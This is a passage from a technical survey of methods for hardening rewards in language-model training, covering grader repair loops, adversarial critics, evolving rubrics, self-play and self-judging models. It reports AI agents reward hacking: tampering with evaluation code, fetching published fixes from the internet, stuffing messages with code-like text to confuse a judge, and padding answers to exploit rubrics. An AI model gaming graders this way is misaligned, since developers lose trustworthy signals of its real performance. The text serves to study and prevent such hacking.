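The weak hacker therefore improved the graders against a much stronger attacker, but an attacker that could read the code still usually succeeded. The other two models showed the same pattern. Their final success rates were about 8% without the code, compared with 49% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with it. Results were weaker on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, where Opus 5's own attacks still succeeded 35.1% of the time, down from 90.1%.

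Access to the code accounted for much of the improvement. When Luna had to attack without it, Opus 5's attacks succeeded against the finished graders 25.8% of the time, about twice as often as when Luna had the code. Repeated rounds also helped. Against an attacker with the code, the success rate fell to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Collecting up to 15 attacks first and then making one checked repair left it at 83.3%. The single repair cost about $0.24 per task and the full loop about $1.45, so some of the loop's advantage may come from the extra spending.

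The checks on patches prevented most false rejections. Without them, honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time, and attacks with the code still succeeded 57.5% of the time. Removing the new solver alone didn't change the honest pass rate, probably because the review and the saved solutions caught most bad patches. But the solver did catch some, including a patch to an image-classification task that passed all 11 saved solutions but would have left behind a file that a new honest solution needed.

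Luna could both solve and hack all 102 tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks too hard for the weaker model. Developers will also need those harder tasks to train stronger models.

### Whether hardened graders reduce hacking in training

Zeng and colleagues did not train a model on the hardened tasks and leave the effect on reward hacking to future work. Low attack rates in an evaluation don't show what would happen in training. After hardening, Opus 5 still hacked 17.6% of the Terminal Bench tasks at least once in three attempts of its own. Training involves far more attempts, so even a rare exploit could become common.

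*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from actual training runs that a patch can hold up. An agent trained on tasks in simulated phone apps learned to fill its messages with code-like text, which confused a judge model that the grader used to compare messages. Froger and colleagues added a general check on writing style, and the hacking stopped in follow-up runs. However, they report no hacking rates, and the weakness was in the judge model, not in the code around it.

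*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports a larger result. The team used a judge model to filter out tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match their tests, and a monitor to look for suspicious steps in the agent's record of actions. With both in place, the share of tasks that agents passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three software benchmarks, and the share they solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Hacking can evidently fall without a loss of ability, but these results don't isolate the effect of patching graders.

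The Qwen Team also argue that hardening the environment isn't enough, because agents can look for answers elsewhere. In training tasks that the team had already partly hardened, agents passed 60% of attempts overall, 41% of those in which they tampered with the evaluation code, and 72% of those in which they retrieved a solution. Agents may tamper more often when a task is hard, so these figures don't prove that tampering no longer helped, but agents that copied a solution still often earned a high reward.

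Weak tests may also do less damage than their exploit rates suggest. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a preregistered experiment on simple Python problems that examined whether leaky tests harm training and found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. The paper also cites a project that strengthened the tests in three collections of software tasks and reported gains from training on them.

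### Code repair compared with retraining a network

A patch is code that a person can read. Developers can keep every known exploit and correct solution, and rerun the grader on all of them after each change. Retraining a reward model can change its scores for any answer, including ones the developers never meant to affect, and they can't tell what it learned by reading its parameters.

These advantages depend on running the tests. Rajan had an AI model write tests to block known exploits in software tasks, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct solution. In a run without this check, an AI judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one repair. The sample of tasks is small, but a later version of the procedure, which ran every test, produced working repairs for 290 of 324 wrong bug fixes in a public training set.

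Attacks on graders need checking, just as attacks on reward models do. When Rajan's attacker had not seen the correct fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were in fact the correct fix.

The main weakness of code repair is that a patch blocks only the exploits it covers. *Avalon-M1* reports that after developers removed the later project history from one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched the project or its fix from the internet instead. Maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 software tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found exploits in 23.

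More capable attackers also find more exploits. On 49 tasks from an older benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8% on average. Developers therefore have to repeat the search as models improve. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) does this before training begins, and the search uncovered many exploits that earlier runs had not revealed and that the existing clean-up did not cover.

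Some patches cover much more than others. Banning the number 12.5 stops one program, while moving the Terminal Bench graders to a clean environment cut the success of published exploits by Opus 5 from 95.4% to 18.3% before the fixer had written any patches. But broad changes can break legitimate work. Deleting a project's entire version history would hide the published fix, but some projects need version labels from that history to build, so one protocol in *One to More, More to One* (2026) keeps the labels that predate the bug fix.

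## Critics and rubrics that change with the model

A coded grader can't decide whether a biography is accurate or a medical answer is sensible. For such tasks, developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a judge model check each answer against every item. A long answer can fail in so many ways that the list is either very long or incomplete. Some researchers therefore train a critic to name the criterion an answer is most likely to fail, and others rewrite the rubric as the model's answers change.

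### A critic that looks for the failed criterion

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from a strict aim, which is that an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. The generator should then maximise the average of the product

R(a, c₁) × R(a, c₂) × … × R(a, c_K)

Every factor is 0 or 1, so a single failure makes the whole product 0. The product therefore always equals its smallest factor:

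product of all R(a, c) = minimum over c of R(a, c)

Finding this minimum by brute force means checking every criterion. That is expensive for a biography with 30 facts and impossible for a computer program that has to handle unlimited inputs. RLAC trains a critic to find the minimum instead. The critic reads the prompt and the answer and proposes one criterion. If it picks criterion c with probability q(c), the average result is the sum of q(c) × R(a, c). This average can't be lower than the smallest R, and it equals the smallest R if the critic always picks a failed criterion whenever there is one. Searching for the best critic can therefore replace searching through the list, which gives a minimax game:

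max over generators, min over critics: average of R(a, c)

Here the answer a comes from the generator and the criterion c from the critic.

Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and one of them is false. An evaluator that averages over all the claims gives it 0.95. An evaluator that checks one claim at random finds the error 5% of the time, so the expected reward is also 0.95. A critic that finds the error 80% of the time lowers the expected reward to 0.2, and a perfect critic lowers it to 0, the value of the original product. Correcting the false claim raises the generator's expected reward by 0.05 under averaging and by 0.8 with the 80% critic, so the incentive to fix the last error is 16 times as large with that critic.

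The strict aim also has a drawback early in training, when every answer contains some error. A perfect critic would fail them all, giving the generator nothing to learn from. An imperfect critic is more useful at that stage because it is more likely to pass a nearly correct answer than one with many errors. For example, a random check catches a biography with one false claim 5% of the time and one with ten false claims 50% of the time, so it favours the better biography.

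### The validator

A critic can be mistaken when it claims that something is wrong, so in RLAC an external validator tests each claim. The critic wins if the validator confirms the fault, and the generator wins otherwise. Neither the generator nor the critic ever sees a reference solution.

For biographies, the validator first checks that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic named. Otherwise, the critic could win by citing a false statement that isn't in the biography. The validator then checks the claim with FactScore, a tool that compares single facts with Wikipedia.

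When the generator writes a program, the critic proposes a test input without the expected output. The validator runs both the generator's program and a reference program on that input, and counts a mismatch between their outputs as a fault. The training problems came without reference programs, so Wu and colleagues had another language model write some and kept those that passed the original tests. A mistake in a reference program can make the validator reject a correct program.

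Two examples show what the critic learned. One program was supposed to enlarge a drawing canvas but erased the existing picture. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, where the bug has no effect, while the trained critic used one that already had a drawing on it. In a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic disputed the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, because the prayer took place in a church hall.

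### What RLAC achieved

In the biography experiments, the generator wrote ten drafts for each person, and the critic named four suspected errors in each draft. Both models then trained with DPO. Each of the generator's training pairs contained a draft that passed its checks and one that failed, and each of the critic's pairs contained a confirmed suspicion and an unconfirmed one.

The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model. FactScore is the share of facts that are correct. FactTune-FS, the main competing method, checks every fact in every draft. ArmoRM is a fixed reward model.

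| Method | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Verification calls in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than exhaustive checking and made 5.7 times fewer calls. The reduction was smaller for four-sentence biographies, at 4.4 times, because the exhaustive method had fewer facts to check. RLAC also scored higher on questions about medical conditions, at 0.955 against 0.945.

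The evidence that RLAC needs less computation is stronger than the evidence that it improves factuality. FactScore was both the validator in training and the measure of success, so any errors in FactScore could have inflated the generator's score. The test also covered only 50 people. However, RLAC kept its advantage over three repeated runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, averaging 0.831 compared with 0.793 for FactTune-FS.

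In runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the critic needs to keep learning and whether the validator needs to be right.

| Version | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Validator replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

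Random verdicts left the model slightly worse than before, so the method depends on a reliable validator. The comparison between critics is less clear. Training with the fixed critic led to a slightly higher FactScore, which Wu and colleagues dismiss as superficial because the generator achieved it by writing fewer facts. Readers would probably agree, but RLAC's objective rewards having no false facts, regardless of how many facts there are, and the biographies written after training with the fixed critic had fewer false ones. A developer who wants informative answers has to ask for them separately, for example with a criterion for coverage.

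The critics' hit rates are better evidence for continuing to train the critic. Eventually, the validator confirmed only about 19% of the fixed critic's suspicions. About 18% of the facts in those biographies were still wrong, so the fixed critic had become hardly better than picking a fact at random. The trained critic was still right about 40% of the time.

On programming tasks, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real bug also fell, from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the model's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the trained one. The two final scores differ by only two problems.

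RLAC averaged 53.2 across several programming benchmarks with one starting model and 56.6 with another, compared with 52.3 and 55.9 for training on the dataset's ready-made tests. These gains are small, but RLAC used 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

### Why fixed rubrics saturate

RLAC's critic chooses one criterion for each answer, but most rubric-based training scores every answer on a whole list of criteria. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the highest possible total.

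A criterion on a fixed list gives the most information when some answers meet it and others don't. The standard deviation of the result is 0.5 when half of the answers meet the criterion and 0.22 when 95% do. If every answer meets the criterion, or it is so hard that none does, the standard deviation is zero and the criterion provides no training signal for GRPO.

Saturation can also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose 16 answers all meet every criterion, but the judge wrongly fails one of them on one item. GRPO usually divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so that answer ends up 3.9 standard deviations below the average, however little weight the item has. The update then pushes the policy strongly away from a good answer.

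In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge. Late in training, the model earned 98% of the possible reward. Every 20 steps, they also had GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall for reward models.

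### DR Tulu: new criteria from current answers

One way to keep a rubric informative is to write new criteria from the answers that the model is currently producing. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, did this for a "deep research" agent, a model that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long report with citations. Before training, a language model searches for each question and writes an initial rubric from the documents it finds. These criteria stay in place throughout. In each training step, the system then updates a second set:

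1. The agent writes several reports on the same question.
2. A rubric writer, GPT-4.1, reads the reports, the agent's search results and the existing criteria. It adds positive criteria for strengths or new information that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria for bad habits. One such habit was copying retrieved text word for word, which raises the score for accurate citations.
3. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.
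4. The system deletes the newer criteria on which all the reports got the same score. It ranks the rest by standard deviation and keeps only a fixed number from the top, so the list can't grow without limit.

The rubric writer has an advantage over the agent even when it isn't a better model, because it reads several attempts and all their search results, while the agent has only its own attempt and results. When Shao and colleagues used the agent's own starting model as both rubric writer and judge, 1,000 steps of training still raised the average benchmark score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 points with the GPT models.

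The finished 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning and about level with OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research at 64.9. However, the changing criteria account for only a small part of the gain. An agent trained with only the initial search-based rubrics scored at most two points lower, although the gap widened as training went on. The source of the initial criteria also mattered. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, the model started at 54.7 and reached an average of 56.7 with rubrics based on a search, 55.6 with rubrics written without a search, and 54.8 with a single general rubric for every question.

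Ranking criteria by standard deviation keeps the reward informative, but a criterion can separate answers without being important. If the reports vary more in their headings than in their accuracy, a criterion about headings can displace one about accuracy. The system also discards a negative criterion once no report shows the fault, since every report then gets the same score. If the agent goes back to copying text word for word, the rubric writer has to detect the problem again.

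### EvoRubrics: training the rubric writer

DR Tulu prompts a fixed model to write its rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. Both are the same language model with different adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that the developer can switch on and off.

For each prompt, the policy writes several answers and the rubric writer produces several rubrics. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric. An invented example with three answers and two rubrics shows how the policy and the rubric writer get their rewards from the resulting table of scores.

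| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Policy's reward (row average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| **Answer B** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| **Answer C** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0 | 0.24 | |

The policy learns to write answers like A. The rubric writer learns to write rubrics like the second one, because the standard deviation of a rubric's scores is part of its reward. That reward is the equally weighted sum of four parts:

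- discrimination, the standard deviation just described;
- diversity, which measures how much the criteria within a rubric differ in meaning;
- alignment, a judge's rating of how similar the rubric is to one written in advance, which for the medical training data means a physician's rubric;
- constructiveness, which measures how much the policy's answers improve on the physician's rubric after the policy revises them with the generated one.

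RLAC rewards its critic whenever an answer fails, while EvoRubrics gives its rubric writer no discrimination reward for a rubric that every answer fails. This encourages criteria of medium difficulty, which have to become harder as the policy improves.

Two of the four parts need an existing rubric, so Ding and colleagues also tested a fully self-supervised version that drops alignment and measures constructiveness with the generated rubric. They trained both versions on medical prompts from HealthBench, starting from a 4-billion-parameter model that they had first fine-tuned on another model's answers. The first two columns of results are percentages of the available points. MT-Bench is a ten-point rating of general conversation, and FollowBench is the percentage of prompts on which the model followed all the instructions.

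| Version | HealthBench-Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed physicians' rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics, anchored | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics, self-supervised | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

The self-supervised version did almost as well as the anchored one on HealthBench-Hard, but it fell below the original model on everything else, including a second medical benchmark. Fine-tuning caused part of that loss, and the self-supervised training added to it. The anchored training more than reversed the loss from fine-tuning on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench. Ding and colleagues conclude that the interaction between policy and rubric writer provides a rich enough signal without outside supervision, but their figures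 support this only for prompts like those in the training data.

A likely reason is that the self-supervised writer can earn reward with criteria that are easy to satisfy on revision. If a rubric requires a section headed "Summary", the policy can add one and raise its score without improving the answer. In the anchored version, the same revision earns nothing for constructiveness unless the physician's rubric also rewards it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks of updating policy and rubric together. These risks are greater when one model fills both roles.

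The anchored results also call for some caution, because the same judge model scored the answers in training and in the evaluation of rubric scores, and each experiment ran only once. Training also didn't make the rubric writer a good general evaluator. When a judge used the writer's rubrics to pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 51.9%, still close to chance.

The paper's comparison with an earlier method, OnlineRubrics (2025), is hard to interpret. OnlineRubrics derives new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. In Ding and colleagues' runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 37.7% on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 38.3% for fixed physicians' rubrics and 42.3% for EvoRubrics. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it collapsed to 8.0%, far below its starting point. That result comes from a single run by the developers of a competing method,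 so it is unclear whether the collapse is typical.

### High rubric scores for worse answers

Most of these evaluations measure success with rubrics, so they can't detect faults that the rubrics leave out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults by comparing judges with and without a rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fixed medical and scientific rubrics, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then evaluated the results.

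Some of the reward hacking exploited the judge. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria newly marked as passed by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered a related topic but not the specific point.

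A strong judge does not help with gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
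|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

This probably happened because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including specific content. Criteria of this type, such as mentioning a drug or including a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first type and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The answers also became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

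Suppose a simplified rubric has nine criteria for topics to mention and one for accuracy, all with equal weight. A short, accurate answer that covers four topics scores 0.5, while a long answer that covers eight topics but contains errors scores 0.8. Even a perfect judge would give these scores, so the rubric itself creates an incentive to write the longer answer, because covering four more topics adds more to the score than being accurate does.

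Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational, since they did not train on a rubric with different weights. It also rests on three AI judges, and medical experts might give completeness more weight than those judges did. But the same judges gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so a general preference for short answers can't explain the difference.

### Whether changing the rubric would repair the omissions

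Mahmoud and colleagues suggested online rubric updates and targeted negative criteria as next steps but tested neither. The methods above differ in how likely they are to find what a rubric leaves out.

RLAC would probably reduce the false claims. Its critic can dispute anything in the answer, so a false statement lowers the generator's reward even if no rubric mentions the subject. Padding and irrelevance would be harder to reduce, because the validator would have to decide whether a true sentence was worth including. That can't be checked against Wikipedia, and using a judge model would bring back the errors of an ordinary learned evaluator.

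DR Tulu's negative criteria are closer to what the study recommends, but its selection rule can drop a criterion that is still needed. The system removes a newer criterion when every report gets the same score on it, whether they all pass or all fail. If the policy has learned to pad every answer, they all fail a criterion against padding, so the system removes it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, comparing the trained model with its earlier self exposed the problem. Developers could build this comparison into the method by adding a few of the starting model's answers to each group that the rubric writer reads and the judge scores. The old and new answers would then score differently on the padding criterion, so it would stay in the rubric.

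Anchored EvoRubrics would tend to preserve the omissions. Its alignment reward favours rubrics that resemble the existing one, and its constructiveness reward counts only improvements that the existing rubric measures. If that rubric has no criterion for length, adding one against padding brings no constructiveness reward and may lower the alignment rating. The self-supervised version could add the criterion, but its reward doesn't particularly encourage it. Anchoring protects a rubric writer against drift but also passes on the existing rubric's faults, so developers should check that rubric against judgements made without any rubric before training on it.

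### Repairing, hiding and timing criteria

Several methods from autumn 2026 try to make a rubric more effective without training a critic or a rubric writer. RubricArmor, from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repairs the rubric before training begins. It resembles the hacker–fixer loop for coded graders but works on written criteria. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. Asked for the capital of France, it might name Paris but place it in Asia. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact.

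Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics by using them to choose the better of two answers. Accuracy averaged 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was 72.8% when the system wrote trial answers without trying to exploit the rubric, so these attempts account for much of the gain. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

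Unlike those in the hacker–fixer loop, these acceptance tests don't check that a fresh honest answer still passes, so only the reviewing model can catch a criterion that blocks the attack by rejecting good answers too. Because the repairs end before training starts, RubricArmor can only prevent exploits that its attacker finds by then.

Rubric Dropout leaves the criteria unchanged but hides a random 30% to 50% of them in each training step, scoring all answers to the same prompt on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then no longer earns reward every time. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three criteria all reward tidy organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria as a group, which raises that chance to 50%.

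The method slowed reward hacking but did not stop it. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on scientific questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when about half of the criteria were hidden. Over the last third of training, the score averaged 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it. The model without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping its training at that point would have helped more than dropout did. Yang, Guo and colleagues also show that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, hiding criteria at random only scales the average update by a constant factor. Dropout therefore can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. If the full rubric favours long answers, random subsets of its criteria also favour them on average.

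Three other methods, RARE, RACE and HarnessRL, address the remaining problem of timing by deciding when to revise the evaluator. A late revision may not be enough, since Wolf and colleagues found that a better reward model often failed to correct a policy that had already overoptimised. But developers can't wait for the reward to fall, because it keeps rising while quality declines. Checking quality with a stronger judge is expensive, and the one in the dropout experiments cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

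Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric scores. They suggest using the gap to decide when to stop training, and developers could also use it to decide when to revise the rubric. It can't reveal what the rubric omits, though. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing to the end of training, even though judges without a rubric rated the model worse after those runs than before.

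## Self-play rewards

Developers can avoid deciding when to revise an evaluator by building it from the model in training, so that it changes whenever the model does. The model can earn reward for beating its own answers or those of an earlier version, much as game-playing programs improve by playing against themselves, but something still has to decide which answer is better. Alternatively, one model can both write and judge the answers, as in the self-supervised version of EvoRubrics, though it can then raise its reward by judging more leniently.

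### SPIN: beating the previous version

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, brought this kind of competition to language models with a method called SPIN. It starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning and reuses the same reference answers:

1. The current model answers each prompt.
2. A new version, which starts as a copy, trains to prefer the reference answer to the current model's answer.
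3. The new version becomes the current model, and the process repeats.

The new version's score for an answer y is

s(y) = λ ln(p_new(y) / p_old(y))

and its loss on each pair is ln(1 + exp(s(model's answer) − s(reference))). GAD's discriminator has the same loss, but SPIN doesn't need a separate discriminator. The formula for s is the earlier expression for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ, solved for the score, without a constant that cancels within each pair. Learning the score therefore also updates the policy.

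In the earlier example, 50% of the reference answers and 90% of the model's answers are short. The reference is longer in 45% of pairs and shorter in 5%, so the new version learns to favour long answers. Once half of the model's answers are long, both figures are 25%, and favouring either length gains nothing on average. The same is true of any other feature, so SPIN stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the references.

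The weight λ determines whether the model's share of long answers settles. With perfect training and λ = 2, the share rises from 10% to 25%, 37% and 43% over three rounds. With λ = 0.5, it jumps to 90%, then falls back to 10%, and never settles.

SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a public leaderboard from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts from its original fine-tuning data. More supervised fine-tuning on that data brought no lasting gain and sometimes lowered the scores. SPIN's results were comparable to those of a model trained on 62,000 additional preference pairs. However, like a discriminator, SPIN penalises answers that are better than the references.

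### Preference games

Preference games remove that limit by having a person or a preference model compare two of the model's own answers and choose the better one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea for preferences that no single score can represent.

Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three answers. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Each user is consistent, but two thirds of all users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry reward model can't represent these preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. The table gives the probability that a random user prefers the row's answer to the column's.

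| | A | B | C | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose answer C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B, each in two thirds of comparisons. If each new version of the model gives the answer that beats the previous version's, a model that starts with A will switch to C, then to B, and return to A after three updates. Every version beats the one before it, but the model ends up where it started, so repeated wins over the previous version don't prove progress.

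A policy that gives each answer a third of the time can't be beaten on average, since every answer wins half of its comparisons with the mixture. This policy is the equilibrium of the game, which Swamy and colleagues call a minimax winner. If the policy instead gave A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, C would win 54% of its comparisons, so training would shift the policy towards C.

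Swamy and colleagues sample several outputs from one policy, compare every pair, and reward each output with the share of comparisons it wins. They don't need a second player because the game is symmetric, so two identical copies would receive the same feedback and make the same updates. In simulated control tasks with cyclic preferences, this method consistently found the minimax winner, while training on a reward model always produced a policy that made a single choice.

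Their convergence proof relies on regret, the amount by which the best fixed policy would have outperformed the policies actually used. If total regret after T rounds is R, the average of all T policies comes within 2R/T of the minimax winner, a gap that shrinks to zero for suitable learning algorithms. However, the guarantee covers only this average, and the latest policy may cycle without converging. The 2023 work addressed this with the Nash-MD algorithm, in which the policy plays against a mixture of itself and the starting model. The latest policy then converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, at a rate proportional to 1/T. The proof applies to a policy that stores a separate probability for every answer, which a neural network does not do.

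More recent work keeps the game but changes how to solve it:

- *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone. It samples N answers to a prompt, compares all pairs, and finds a good mixture of the samples through self-play.
- *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the latest policy converges, at a speed that depends on the structure of the preferences.
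- *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the game to diffusion models, which generate images. An extra KL penalty keeps each new policy close to the previous one and makes training more stable.

Preference games solve the problem of cyclic preferences, but they don't make the preference model more accurate. If it stays fixed, the policy can still exploit the model's errors.

### A judge that approves everything

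Using one model as both generator and judge means that the judge does change. It also saves the cost of a separate reward model. The average reward is then

sum over answers y of π(y) × ρ(y)

where π(y) is the model's probability of writing y and ρ(y) is the score it gives y as a judge. Training can raise this sum by making good answers more likely or by raising the scores of answers the model already writes. Both π and ρ depend on the same weights, and nothing in the formula favours better answers over a more lenient judge.

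In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) observed the result in a 7-billion-parameter model that graded its own answers against checklists. Its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell by about 19 points in 400 steps. The judge had drifted towards approving everything. Dash and colleagues blame shared blind spots as well as the shared weights. The mistakes the generator makes most easily may also be the ones the judge most confidently marks as correct.

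They added three safeguards. The judge votes several times on each checklist item to reduce noise. It also trains on examples with known labels and on recent answers where its votes were fairly clear. Finally, a penalty discourages "yes" votes on selected items in answers that did not pass the whole checklist.

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
| Shared with the generator, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
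| Starting model, kept separate | 200 | 73.8 |
| Shared, with labelled examples, penalty and three votes | 100 | 75.6 |
| The same, with recent answers added | 100 | 76.3 |
| The same, with eight votes | 100 | 77.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, kept separate | 500 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, kept separate | 500 | 85.0 |

The safeguards turned a loss into a gain of about three points, while using a separate copy of the starting model as the judge brought no gain. But the safeguarded runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the judge would stay reliable for the 400 steps over which the unprotected model declined. Stronger separate judges produced much larger gains, though they were used in longer training runs. The penalty also needs careful tuning. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score from 75.6 to 74.8, probably because the judge began to reject good answers.

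### A verifier that rejects everything

A shared judge can also become too strict. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems without correct answers. A simple way to do this is to sample many solutions and reward the most common answer. This works at first, but it also makes the model's answers more uniform, including its wrong ones. Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. In one run, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 95% to 80%.

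CoVerRL has the model that generates solutions also verify those that reach the majority answer, and discards the problem if most verdicts are negative. To train the verifier, it labels the majority answer as correct and the least common answer as wrong. Some of these labels are wrong, but they are right often enough at the start for the verifier to learn from them.

As a comparison, Pan and colleagues also combined majority voting with an existing method for verifying and revising solutions. The verifier came to reject almost everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They explain that solutions with the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong solutions vary widely, so a verifier trained on an unbalanced sample learns mostly what wrong solutions look like. An unbalanced sample can also reward rejection directly. If 70% of the labels are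 "wrong", a verifier that rejects every solution without checking it is right 70% of the time, compared with half the time when the two labels are equally common.

CoVerRL uses equal numbers and also replaces PPO with GRPO, so the comparison doesn't show which change prevented the collapse. Across three models, its average final accuracy was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with majority voting alone. With the smallest model, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier caught rose from 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of correct ones. The verifier was still useful despite the errors it missed, because it could reject a popular answer for faulty reasoning. Discarding problems on which the model's answers disagreed helped only temporarily, because the answers became more uniform during training.

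### Safe scores and empty programs

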